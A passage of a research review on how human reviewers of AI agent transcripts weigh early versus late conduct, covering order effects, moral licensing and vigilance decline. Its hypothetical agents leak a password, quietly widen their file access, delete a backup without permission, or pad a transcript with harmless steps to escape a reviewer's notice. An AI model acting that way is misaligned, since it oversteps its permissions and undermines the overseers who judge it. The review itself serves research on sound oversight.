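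Recency can also arise without contrast, from base-rate neglect. This is the tendency to give too little weight to what one already knew, such as how rare a disease is, when new evidence arrives. If people do this every time they update, they discount the oldest evidence again and again. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, express this in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

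new log-odds = ω₁ × old log-odds + ω₂ × log-odds from the new item

Both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. In the researchers' simulation of base-rate neglect, ω₁ is 0.88, so every item loses 12% of its influence each time another arrives. After eight items, the first counts about 41% as much as the last.

Ashinoff and colleagues showed people eight beads, one at a time, from a hidden box that contained mostly blue or mostly green beads. Participants judged which box it was before the first bead and again after each one. The researchers paired each sequence with its reverse and analysed data from 151 people in the first study. Participants were more confident of the correct box when the beads that favoured it came late, especially if the sequence was very lopsided.

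All the beads stayed on the screen, so forgetting them can't explain the result. Ashinoff and colleagues favor the explanation that people have a vague sense of their own earlier belief and reasonably give it less weight. If so, letting reviewers scroll back through a transcript won't be enough to prevent recency effects, because people in the beads task could already look back at the evidence.

Base-rate neglect also limits how confident anyone can become. In the simulation, ω₂ was 0.51 for boxes with a 60:40 mix of colours. With the simulation's weights, a person who saw an endless run of blue beads would never be more than about 85% sure that the box was mostly blue. One green bead would then lower this to about 79%. So even a reader who discounts the past heavily won't necessarily turn against an agent over one late lapse. The reader would have to see the lapse as much stronger evidence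 against the agent than the ordinary steps are in its favour.

When participants in *Time for an update* (Schreiner et al., 2024) read a series of fictitious study results about fictitious hypotheses, they also gave the most recent result more weight than earlier ones.

Some of Ashinoff and colleagues' participants gave their earlier beliefs too much weight rather than too little. Sarnoff found substantial order effects in only a quarter to a third of participants. Those participants overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they had believed. If the same proportion of reviewers were sensitive to order, majority voting would reduce the problem but not remove it, because between 16% and 26% of randomly chosen panels of three would still have an order-sensitive majority.

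### Series that last longer

A series of eight beads or eight items of evidence is still short. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* examines a longer one, using a gambling task in which people decide how far to inflate balloons. The paper treats the history of earlier balloons as a long series of complex evidence. First experiences had a lasting effect on how much risk people took, but recent outcomes weakened that effect. This is some evidence for both primacy and recency in a long series, though people in this task, unlike transcript reviewers, act at every step and learn from the consequences.

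In *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, Rottman and Zhang (2025) used a smartphone experiment to spread a learning task over many days. People saw 24 events involving a cause and its possible effect, such as an allergy medicine and tiredness, and the strength of the relation changed during the task. People were able to notice the change, which is hard to explain if they keep only a running opinion. A reader who stored only the current value of S could say how good the agent seems now, but not that it had become worse.

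Reviewers may therefore know more about a transcript than their overall rating shows. A reviewer who gives an agent 8 out of 10 might still answer yes when asked whether its behaviour got worse. Adding that question to a rating form takes almost no effort.

According to Rottman and Zhang, earlier experiments on causal learning found primacy in some cases and recency in others, and the effects were usually subtle. Giving people more to hold in memory moved their judgments toward recency. But Wu and colleagues found that a heavier memory load strengthened the effect of an early anchor. The results may differ because a numerical anchor is easy to remember under pressure, while an early hypothesis about cause and effect takes effort to maintain. It is therefore unclear whether the mental effort of reading a long transcript would shift ratings toward primacy or recency.

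The wording of the question can also matter. Rottman and Zhang describe an experiment by Matute and colleagues in which people roughly averaged all the evidence when they judged how strong a causal relation was, but relied more on recent evidence when they predicted what would happen next. "How safely did the agent behave in this transcript?" resembles the first kind of question, and "Would you let this agent continue?" resembles the second. Two labs could therefore find different order effects in the same transcripts if each asked a different one of these questions. Giving more weight to recent behaviour may be reasonable when answering the second question, since that behaviour may be a better guide to what the agent will do next.

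### Scoring while reading and giving one verdict

The evidence for recency is strongest when a reviewer keeps updating a score for the agent's conduct so far and the last score becomes the verdict. Contrast would make such a reviewer judge misconduct more harshly when it follows good work. This prediction applies less directly if the reviewer scores each segment by itself and software combines the scores. Contrast could still lower the score of a bad segment that follows good ones, but the reviewer would no longer discount the early segments when forming the total.

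The experiments don't support one prediction for all reviewers who give a single verdict at the end. The auditors and the raters of job candidates showed recency, while Qiao and Lagnado's participants showed no clear effect when they judged the evidence in blocks. Primacy in final answers is best established for short, simple material such as Asch's adjectives. The model's prediction of primacy in long transcripts depends on fatigue, and the experiments on jurors, auditors and job candidates were too short to test that prediction.

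How reviewers judge a transcript as they read may matter more than the rating form. Someone who writes "good so far" in their notes after every page is judging step by step, even if the lab collects only one rating.

All of this assumes that the reader takes in each item, which is a much less safe assumption for a transcript with hundreds of steps than it was for eight beads or two role-plays. In the ten-segment example, a bad tenth segment lowers the reader's belief from 0.98, where it stood after nine good segments, to 0.69. If the reader skims past the leaked password in that segment, the belief stays at 0.98 or goes up.

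## How do people weigh early and late turns when they rate robots and chatbots?

Several groups of researchers have asked people to rate a machine's work both piece by piece and as a whole, which is closer to reviewing a transcript than judging a criminal case is. In most of these studies, the end influenced the overall rating most. A few suggest the opposite, and only some of the researchers varied the order of the pieces. The machines were far less capable than today's agents, but the useful evidence is how people judged them.

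### The same robot in three orders

Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues, in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, made six videos of an industrial robot arm fetching parts for a small flat-pack table. The robot delivered everything requested in two videos, only some of the parts in another two, and nothing in the last two. They showed all six videos to 53 people online, in one of three orders. One group saw the failures first and the successes last, another saw the reverse, and the third saw the failures in the middle.

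After each video, participants answered an attention-check question and rated how competently the robot had performed in that video. After the sixth video, they played a short memory game to separate the videos from the final survey, in which they rated the robot as a whole. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Position of the failures | Average of the six video ratings | Similar question at the end | Final competence scale | Final trust scale |
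|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.46 | 3.44 | 2.93 | 3.68 |
| Middle | 3.73 | 3.56 | 2.88 | 3.65 |
| Last | 3.61 | 2.18 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

The average video ratings were about the same in all three groups, as expected, since everyone saw the same videos. The final ratings were much lower only when the failures came last. With about 18 people in each group, though, the true gap could be considerably smaller than the 0.9 points observed on the competence scale.

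Failures at the start did not do detectably more harm than failures in the middle. This is a weak test of primacy because the endings also differed slightly. The group that saw the failures first ended with two full successes, while the other group ended with a partial success and a full one. The better ending could have offset a small negative effect of the bad start.

Greater weight on later videos can't explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised the final rating above the video average when the successes came last. Instead, the two were almost identical, at 3.44 and 3.46. Perhaps late failures lower a rating more than late successes raise it. Or people may rate the robot as a whole more harshly than single videos, since it fully completed only two of six tasks, and the late successes offset this. Either way, the result is the opposite of what the primacy hypothesis predicts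 for late misconduct.

The experiment tests how people weigh failures rather than whether they notice them, because a robot that delivers nothing is hard to miss, especially with an attention check after each video. The failures also made up a third of the robot's work, so the results may not apply to a single bad step after hundreds of good ones.

Luebbers and colleagues advise researchers not to end an experiment on an unusual failure and to be careful about starting with one. If the failure has to come at the end, they suggest collecting ratings at intervals and averaging them, though too many questionnaires may bore or tire participants. Leaving more time between major events may also help.

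They also propose that robots could exploit the effect, for example by scheduling risky tasks away from the beginning and end, or by prolonging an interaction after a failure so that the failure matters less. If a person trusted the robot too much, it could instead put risky tasks at the beginning or end, where failures would stand out. An AI agent could benefit from extra steps after a failure without intending to. If it leaked a password and then spent twenty steps tidying files, a reviewer with a recency bias would rate it higher than if the leak had come last. Training on such ratings could then reward agents for ending with harmless steps.

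### Chatbots scored reply by reply

In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to chat with one of four related chatbots developed at Facebook, with six turns per side. The workers marked each of the bot's replies as engaging, human-like or interesting, or as none of these, and gave the bot scores from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers collected roughly 270 chats and used a regression to estimate how strongly the marks for each reply predicted the final score, holding the marks for the other replies constant. Marks for later replies generally predicted it more strongly, which the researchers interpret as a possible recency bias.

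The content of the replies could also explain this. Every chat began with the worker typing "Hi!", so the bot's first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries. A worker has little reason to base a final score on a greeting, wherever it appears in the chat. To separate position from content, the researchers would have had to put the same reply at different points, which is difficult in a live conversation.

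Smith and colleagues also compared several ways of collecting ratings, to see which was best at telling a stronger bot from a weaker one. Some workers chatted and chose between two bots' replies at every turn. Others read two finished chats and chose the better bot. The workers in the regression study rated only one bot, both reply by reply and at the end. No method was best for every kind of difference:

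- **Replies that don't fit the conversation.** One of the bots had no training on dialogue datasets and often gave replies that made little sense in context. Workers who chose between replies while chatting preferred the stronger bot in 93% of chats, compared with 70% of choices by workers who read finished chats.
- **Length of replies.** The two comparison methods picked the bot with longer replies 74% and 77% of the time. Separate ratings of each bot favoured it only 55% to 58% of the time, probably because the difference in length is obvious only side by side.
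- **Size of the model.** The larger and smaller bots were hard to tell apart. Scores for the whole chat favoured the larger one 60% of the time, while choices between replies were close to a coin toss, at 49%.

The 93% figure somewhat overstates the advantage of judging during the chat, because it is the share of conversations in which the stronger bot won more turns. The stronger bot won 82% of the individual choices after the first turn, still well above 70%.

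Smith and colleagues suggest that nonsense is very obvious to people during a conversation but less obvious to someone reading it afterwards. Seeing two replies to the same message probably also helped. Workers who chatted with only one bot did no better than readers on which bot they preferred, with 71% favouring the stronger one. But on which bot seemed more human, their scores favoured the stronger bot 73% of the time, while readers picked it only 54% of the time. So taking part may help people notice some faults, an advantage that transcript reviewers don't have.

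Raters can also miss problems when they judge each reply separately, because repetition and contradiction only become visible over several turns. In the same way, a reviewer who scores an agent's steps one at a time could miss that the agent is slowly widening its own access to a company's files if each step looks reasonable.

### Searches and recommendations

People who search the web also seem to judge a session largely by its end. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which people did complex search tasks. Their satisfaction with the whole session correlated most with the last query. Within a single query's results, however, the relevance of the top-ranked documents had an important effect, which the researchers call primacy. This may reflect what people read more than how they weigh it, since many never reach the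 bottom of a results page.

In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) studied outside readers, whose position is more like a transcript reviewer's. Five online workers rated each of 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They first rated three selected replies and then, on a new page, the whole conversation. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than the preceding turns did. About 11% of the workers' comments mentioned a success at the end, such as a good film suggestion after several poor ones.

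But these workers may have been judging the outcome rather than showing an order effect. The conversation was meant to find a film, so it worked if the final suggestion was successful. Judging by the outcome is sensible for a film search, but not for a safety review.

The main evidence in the other direction comes from *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 1,131 Chinese conversations in which 51 users brought their own questions to 25 people playing an AI search assistant. Afterwards, the users rated each of the assistant's turns and then the whole conversation. Nine outside annotators also read and rated conversations.

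Chu and colleagues predicted users' overall satisfaction from a weighted sum of the turn ratings, with weights that could rise, fall or curve over the conversation. Predictions were better when early turns had more weight, so they conclude that users focus more on these turns. They tested the weighting by predicting which of two conversations the same user had found more satisfying. With a basic method for combining ratings, weighting by position raised accuracy from 64.6% to 67.1% using the outside annotators' turn ratings, and from 86.3% to 87.4% using the users' own.

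These gains are small, and neither was statistically significant in Chu and colleagues' own test. The conversations were also short, averaging about three assistant turns, so "early" mostly means the first of three. In a search, the first answer usually responds to the question the user came with, and later ones may deal with side issues, so users may care more about the first answer because of what it contains. Outsiders may also be better at guessing how users felt about the early turns, which could explain the larger gain with the outsiders' ratings.

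In some of these results, how well a turn went may matter more than its position. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to predict how users of Amazon's Alexa would rate a whole conversation. In a sample conversation of twelve turns, the model put more weight on the bad turns wherever they were. A poor third turn had a weight of 0.087, and a good eighth turn had 0.078. If people also weigh bad turns more and tend to give up after one, the last turn will often look influential only because it went badly.

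This is only a possibility, because Bodigutla and colleagues show the weights for just two conversations, and a model's weights may not match a person's. Chu and colleagues found the reverse in their data, where highly rated turns predicted overall satisfaction better. They suspect the outside annotators' low ratings were less reliable.

### Early errors and trust in AI

Experiments on trust usually measure how people feel about relying on a system, which is slightly different from how well it behaved. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) had people check 40 images of insects and similar animals, each with a name that supposedly came from an AI system. Of these names, 19 were correct and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. About half of the 111 people in the analysis had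 studied entomology for at least a year, and the others knew little about it.

Participants rated their trust in the system so far after every five images. The experts' average trust over the eight ratings was significantly lower when the errors came first. The novices trusted the system regardless of order, apparently because they couldn't recognise the errors.

Most of the difference in average trust could be arithmetic, so it may be weaker evidence of primacy than it looks. An average of running ratings depends on order even when the rater is unbiased. Suppose an unbiased person reports the exact share of correct names so far. Their eight reports would average about 80% if the correct names came first and 17% if the wrong ones did, even though the last report would be 47.5% either way.

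When the errors came first in the experiment, the experts' trust stayed low and rose only slightly, even though the last 19 names were all correct. One expert noticed the improvement but said that "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Experts who saw the correct names first also gave higher final estimates of the system's accuracy than those who saw the errors first. However, the effect of order on the final trust questionnaire was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

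The first impressions that lasted were mostly bad ones. Of the 28 experts who saw the correct names first, 21 said their trust had fallen by the end. The good start may have led them to overestimate accuracy, but it didn't stop them from noticing the late errors or caring about them. This group is more relevant to the worry about late misconduct than the group that saw the errors first.

Trust can also recover after a bad start. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) asked 201 people to find suitable housing in three sessions over a week, with optional advice from an AI system. They varied whether the advice was accurate and measured trust after each session. First impressions strongly influenced trust, but it recovered and even improved significantly when accurate advice followed a faulty first session. The change was gradual, which suggests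 that a few good steps after a bad one may not be enough to restore trust.

Research on driving robots is similarly mixed. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite work by Desai and colleagues in which early unreliability affected trust more than later unreliability. Luebbers and colleagues describe another experiment by Desai's group, in which people were slightly more likely to take over the controls when the robot became unreliable in the middle or later part of a run, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

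Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, provide newer evidence that such impressions change slowly. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial and changed their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required.

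Biswas and colleagues placed the assistant's errors at random, so they didn't test whether early errors matter more than late ones. People who update slowly would still hold an early opinion for longer than the evidence justifies. An agent that begins well could therefore keep a good rating despite later errors, though the robot experiment shows that people can turn against a machine quickly after obvious failures.

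### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why their results conflict.

| Study | What people rated | Length | Most influential part | Did the researchers vary the order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luebbers and colleagues | Videos of a robot | 6 videos | End | Yes |
| Smith and colleagues | Their own chats | 6 replies | End | No |
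| *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* | Their own searches | Several queries | End | No |
| Siro and colleagues | Other people's conversations | 3 rated replies, then the whole | End | No |
| Chu and colleagues | Their own conversations | About 3 assistant turns | Beginning, weakly | No |
| Nourani and colleagues | Names for images | 40 images | Beginning, for experts | Yes |

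Recency appeared both when people rated their own chats and searches and when they watched a robot or read someone else's conversation, so taking part doesn't explain the direction of the effect. But participants and observers can rate the same conversation differently. In Chu and colleagues' study, the median rating from outside annotators before any discussion matched the user's overall rating in only a third of conversations, or 62% if the top two grades counted as one. Some users were unhappy about slow replies or an aggressive tone, which the outsiders had overlooked or minded less. Users and outsiders agreed somewhat more often about single turns than about whole conversations.

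Length doesn't explain the direction of the order effect either. The longest series, with 40 images, gave some support for primacy, as the belief-adjustment model predicts for long series. But the shortest, with about three turns, also gave some support for primacy. Many agent transcripts have far more than 40 steps, and people can judge each image without remembering the others.

The difference between correlational studies and experiments is more important. When researchers only observe which turns predict the overall rating, they can't separate the effect of a turn's position from the effect of its content. The first answer in a search and the last suggestion in a conversation about films may each matter because of their function rather than their position. The two experiments avoid this problem because participants saw the same material in different orders, but their results still differ.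 One reason may be that the robot's failures were obvious to everyone, while participants had to recognise that the insect names were wrong. A reviewer who doesn't know a codebase may be more like the novices, whose ratings showed no order effect because they didn't notice the errors.

Having people rate individual parts before giving an overall rating may also have pushed the results toward recency. Luebbers, Smith, Siro, Chu and their colleagues all used this procedure, so none of them tested people who read to the end and gave one verdict. Luebbers and colleagues describe a study that comes closer, in which participants watched a video of an ultimate Frisbee player whose demonstrations went from strong to weak or from weak to strong. Those who judged the player's ability once, at the end, showed primacy, while those who judged it after every skill did not.

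Whether an event is good or bad could also matter. In another experiment that Luebbers and colleagues describe, people read daily accounts of an imaginary hotel stay. Bad experiences affected their satisfaction more when they came late, and good experiences affected it more when they came early. Both effects would apply to a transcript that begins with excellent work and ends with misconduct, one raising the overall rating and the other lowering it.

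## Does good early conduct excuse misconduct that the reviewer has seen?

A reviewer who has noticed a late violation still has to decide how much it counts, and research on how people judge each other supports two opposing predictions. People tend to treat one immoral act as more revealing than many decent ones, which would make a late violation count heavily. But they also forgive a wrong more readily if the wrongdoer has a good record. Which tendency is stronger seems to depend on the act, especially on how clearly it breaks a rule.

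### One bad act against many good ones

In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer proposed that people make different assumptions about morality and ability. Most people assume that an honest person almost never steals but a thief behaves honestly much of the time, so they learn more about someone's morality from a theft than from an honest act. They also assume that a strong chess player sometimes blunders but a weak one can't play a brilliant game, so they learn more about a player's ability from a brilliant game than from a blunder. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found the matching pattern in experiments published in 1987, where bad behaviour had more influence on judgments of morality and good performance had more influence on judgments of ability. In a 1989 review, they argued that a behaviour has more influence when it better distinguishes one kind of person from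 another.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a trustworthy agent commits a clear violation in one segment out of 1,000, and an untrustworthy agent does so in one out of 10. A violation is then 100 times as likely to come from the untrustworthy agent, while a clean segment is only 1.11 times as likely to come from the trustworthy one, so it takes about 44 clean segments to offset one violation. Now suppose a capable agent solves 70% of hard problems and a weak one solves 5%. A success is then 14 times as likely to come from the capable agent, while a failure is only about 3 times as likely to come from the weak one, so one success outweighs two failures.

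A long transcript may well contain more than 44 clean segments, but a clean segment is evidence of trustworthiness only if the agent had a chance to misbehave in it. For example, a hundred segments of formatting tables provide no evidence about how the agent handles passwords.

If reviewers reason this way, safety and quality ratings of the same transcript could show different patterns. When an agent works well and then does something bad, its safety rating should drop sharply, which looks like recency, while its quality rating should hold up, which looks like primacy. When the bad part comes first, the safety rating should stay low, which looks like primacy, and the quality rating should recover, which looks like recency. Neither result would be a true order effect, because the ratings would depend on the content of the bad part regardless of its position. A researcher who tests only transcripts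 that start well and end badly could easily mistake this effect of content for an order effect.

The two ratings may also affect each other. *If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) describes four experiments with 1,418 people in total on how information about someone's morality shapes impressions of their ability, and vice versa. As the title suggests, a reviewer who has just marked an agent as unsafe may also think less of its code.

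People differ in how much more weight they give to bad acts than to good ones. *Focusing on the positive or the negative* compared people who see themselves mainly as individuals with people who see themselves mainly through their relationships. The second group changed their impressions more for someone who improved than for someone who got worse. In a second study, participants rated a person's morality from descriptions of behaviour. Relationship-minded participants gave bad behaviour less extra weight than the others did, but they didn't give good behaviour more weight than bad.

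### A good record as an excuse

Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, studied when a person's good deeds lead observers to excuse a later wrong. When the wrong was blatant, good deeds helped only if they were in a different area. Participants were more willing to excuse sexual harassment by someone who had fought drug use among teenagers, but not by someone who had fought sexual harassment, because that person looked like a hypocrite. When it was unclear whether the behaviour was harassment, both records made participants more willing to excuse it, but only the record of fighting harassment did so by changing how they interpreted the behaviour.

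Psychologists distinguish two ways a good record can help. Moral credits partly offset an act that observers still consider wrong. Moral credentials make the act itself look less wrong, much as Asch's opening adjectives changed the meaning of later ones. *Licensing via Credentials* predicts that credentials work best for ambiguous acts, because they allow more than one interpretation.

Ran, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace*, tested a kind of misconduct similar to what a safety reviewer might see. They told 355 students at Peking University about Li, who hacked into other players' online game accounts, altered their data and gave some of the accounts to friends. Half the students first read that Li had run online campaigns that raised nearly 800,000 yuan for earthquake victims. All the students then answered nine questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7,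 about how much they condemned Li and the hacking. Condemnation averaged 4.75 among students who had read about the charity work and 5.85 among those who had not, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations.

That is a large effect, although students who knew about the charity work still condemned the hacking on the whole. Ran and colleagues conclude that Li had earned credits rather than credentials. The evidence for that is weak, since we would also expect an average of 4.75 if the charity work had made the hacking look somewhat less bad. The questions covered both the person and the act. A milder view of Li isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who raises a fortune for earthquake victims is arguably a better person than someone readers know only as a hacker. However, the results were similar when the researchers analysed the questions about the act separately.

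In the second study, with 170 students, a good record again lowered condemnation, from 5.71 with no record to 4.81. A bad record, in which Li had paid people to praise an online shop, raised it only to 5.97, which wasn't significantly different from having no record. The scale may have left little room for harsher scores. In the third study, students condemned Li more if the victim attended their own university, but a good record still lowered condemnation. So a reviewer who works for the company that an agent has harmed may be stricter but still be influenced by the agent's good record.

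A shift of this size would barely change some overall ratings. In the ten-segment example from the first section, the bad segment scores 1 and the others score 9. If the bad segment's score rose in proportion to the drop in condemnation of Li, it would be about 2.5, and the plain average would rise from 8.2 to 8.35. If the overall rating were the lowest segment score, it would rise by the full 1.5 points, but the agent would still fail. Excusing matters most when it leads the reviewer to judge a borderline act acceptable.

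These experiments don't show an order effect. Ran and colleagues compared a good record with no record and always put the good deed first, so a good deed described after the hacking might have helped just as much. The position of mitigating facts did matter in Conder, Jaeger and Lane's first study, but those facts were about the wrongdoer's background, not good deeds.

### Misconduct that grows in small steps

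Agents can also get worse gradually. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) is the best-known evidence that people accept wrongdoing more easily when it develops gradually, but Max Bazerman has since disowned the paper. He wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, which did not confirm the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report who collected the data for their joint papers. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data.

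In the original first study, 76 people approved or rejected estimates of the money in a jar of pennies, which always held about $10. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the others, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. Over the last six rounds, which were identical for both groups, the gradual group approved 52% of the estimates, compared with 24% for the other group. Participants earned money for approving estimates, with a small risk of a fine. In the fourth study, 65 people earned money only for judging correctly, and the approval rates were 19% for the gradual group and 3% for the other group.

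Even if the numbers were sound, they would be weak evidence about whether people excuse misconduct. The group that saw the sudden jump had just seen ten accurate examples of what $10 of pennies looks like, while the other group's examples had become steadily more misleading. In the second study, participants made their own estimates after twelve rounds, and the gradual group's averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23. Some of them had apparently lost track of the true amount, so they were closer to missing the misconduct than to excusing it.

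*Gradual escalation* (Hartson and Sherman, 2012) provides separate evidence on gradual wrongdoing, though unlike Gino and Bazerman, it didn't compare gradual change with sudden change. In the study, 118 students read an eleven-part story in which a man's behaviour on a date slowly escalates to rape. After each part, half the students rated how appropriate his behaviour was on a nine-point scale. Women who gave these ratings later judged him less guilty than women who only read the story (5.06 compared with 5.52 out of 7). Giving ratings made no significant difference among men.

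Hartson and Sherman think the softening happens because people who have approved the early steps feel committed to that view, and because a graded scale lets each step seem only slightly worse than the last. In a second study, with 82 women, the average guilt rating was 4.85 when they had rated each part on a graded scale, 5.28 when they had given yes-or-no ratings and 5.38 when they had not rated the parts. Having to call each part either appropriate or inappropriate seems to have prevented the softening.

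The scale may have had this effect even without a gradual story. In a third study, 29 women read only the final part, with no escalation, and those who had first given a yes-or-no answer still rated the man guiltier (5.93) than those who had used the graded scale (4.53). The samples were small and several of the results only just reached significance. These results are a reason to think carefully about the response scale, but they don't establish that people judge gradual misconduct more leniently.

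### An agent that stops asking

Suppose an agent is freeing up space on a company's server. It names the file and asks the user for permission before each of its first 20 deletions, and the user always agrees. Near the end, it deletes a database backup without asking. The reviewer reads this step and understands what happened.

A strict reviewer could argue that the 20 requests make the deletion worse, because they show that the agent could ask and had treated asking as the rule. A lenient reviewer who had watched a careful agent for an hour might assume that it had reason to think the user's earlier answers covered this file. The research on people suggests that the details of the ending would determine which view reviewers take.

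| How the transcript goes | Likely effect of the good early conduct |
|---|---|
| The user approved deleting "old copies", and the backup might be one | Excuses the deletion by making it look authorised |
| The user said to keep all backups | Little help, and the agent may look hypocritical |
| The user said to keep all backups, and the early good conduct was reporting a security flaw | May soften the verdict, although the violation is clear |
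| The agent asks about files, then whole folders, then only reports its deletions, then says nothing | Uncertain, because the evidence on gradual change is poor |
| The agent writes that the user would probably refuse, so it won't ask | Little help, because no innocent explanation is left |

In the first case, the lenient reviewer may be right. The third case is more worrying, because most of the good conduct in a long transcript has nothing to do with the rule the agent breaks. But the good deeds that Effron and Monin studied were moral ones, such as campaigning against drug use, so fixing bugs well may not earn an agent the same forgiveness.

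A sudden switch from asking to not asking gives the reviewer a clear contrast, and Li and colleagues' work on daily impressions suggests that bad news counts for more when it clashes with a good impression. In the gradual version, each step looks much like the one before. The user may also have read the agent's reports without objecting, which a reviewer could reasonably take as permission. But the gradual version contains several lapses rather than one, so a reviewer who looks back from the end has more to hold against the agent.

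Transcripts often give better evidence of intent than the short stories in these experiments, because they may include the agent's written reasoning. If the agent doesn't explain an action, the reviewer can still assume it meant well. A polite explanation may also reassure the reviewer more than it should.

The charge of hypocrisy may apply differently to an AI agent than to a person. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* contrasts two theories of why people object to hypocrites. The first is that hypocrites send false signals about how moral they are, and an agent's 20 requests for permission could easily look like false signals. The second is that hypocrites enjoy moral benefits they haven't earned, such as feeling more virtuous than they should. This second objection has less force if the reviewer doesn't think the agent feels anything.

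### A mistake or a wrong?

All the experiments above concern judgments of people. There seems to be no published test in which an AI agent behaves either well or neutrally, then commits the same violation in either case, and people judge how bad the violation was. The robot that failed to deliver furniture parts and the system that misnamed insects, both described in the previous section, were incompetent rather than immoral.

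People judge AI systems in moral terms. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Readers of the first version thought the assistant more likely to act immorally in other ways, whether it was a chatbot or a person, and they judged the chatbot more harshly than the person. In a second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the story called it simply an AI or a human. These readers judged the AI less harshly than the human, so it is unclear whether people are generally stricter with AI.

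Manoli and colleagues made the harmful act plainly deliberate, but it is often unclear whether a harmful act at the end of a real transcript was deliberate. A reviewer may see the deleted backup as a technical error, in which case the assumptions about ability apply and 20 careful deletions suggest a good agent that slipped once. If the reviewer sees it as a choice to ignore the user, the assumptions about morality apply and the same 20 deletions count for much less. To find out which view reviewers took, an experimenter could ask them, after the overall rating, whether they thought the agent had made a mistake or knowingly broken a rule.

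## Do reviewers fail to notice misconduct that comes late?

A reviewer may overlook a late violation and so never judge it. Psychologists have studied such misses since the 1940s, mostly in people who watch dials or search X-rays and luggage scans. They have found several causes, most of which could make reviewers miss late misconduct even if the early steps didn't affect their opinion of the agent.

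### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), the theory assumes that every item gives the observer some evidence that a target is present. Targets give more evidence on average than other items, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a target. For a transcript reviewer, sensitivity is the ability to tell a bad step from a harmless one, and the criterion is how suspicious a step must look before they flag it.

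Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion halfway between the two averages. This reviewer flags 84% of bad steps and 16% of harmless ones. If sensitivity falls to 1 and the criterion stays halfway, the reviewer flags 69% of bad steps and 31% of harmless ones. If sensitivity stays at 2 but the criterion rises by half a standard deviation, the reviewer also flags 69% of bad steps but only 7% of harmless ones. So researchers can't tell whether sensitivity or the criterion changed if they only know the share of bad steps flagged. They also need the share of harmless steps flagged, which a single safe or unsafe label for the whole transcript doesn't record.

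A high criterion also makes it harder to distinguish missing misconduct from excusing it. The reviewer may have looked at the step, found it slightly odd and moved on.

### Fewer detections over long watches

In 1948, Norman Mackworth reported that people who watch or listen for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes, with a clear decline after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then.

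The most consistent change over a long watch is that people raise their criterion for reporting a target, so they report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms. Whether sensitivity falls too is disputed. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found an average drop in sensitivity of 0.71, a fairly large effect. Thomson and colleagues later argued that some of these drops aren't real. If people hardly ever raise false alarms, a higher criterion makes them report fewer targets but can't reduce false alarms much further, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to spot the names of four-legged animals and included the names of other creatures as lures. When they compared only the targets and the lures, the criterion rose but sensitivity didn't fall.

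People may also stop paying attention for a while, which reduces both detections and false alarms. When researchers reanalysed one large study with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity.

Another explanation is that people begin by expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this. Unlike tiredness, this explanation depends on what people learn from the uneventful early part of the watch. A reviewer who reads 200 clean steps could likewise stop expecting a violation, without forming any opinion of the agent.

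The decline may be weaker for transcripts than for laboratory signals. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline if the signals stay visible, as the steps of a transcript do. But if a reviewer scrolls quickly, each step is visible only briefly, much like a laboratory signal.

### Rare violations

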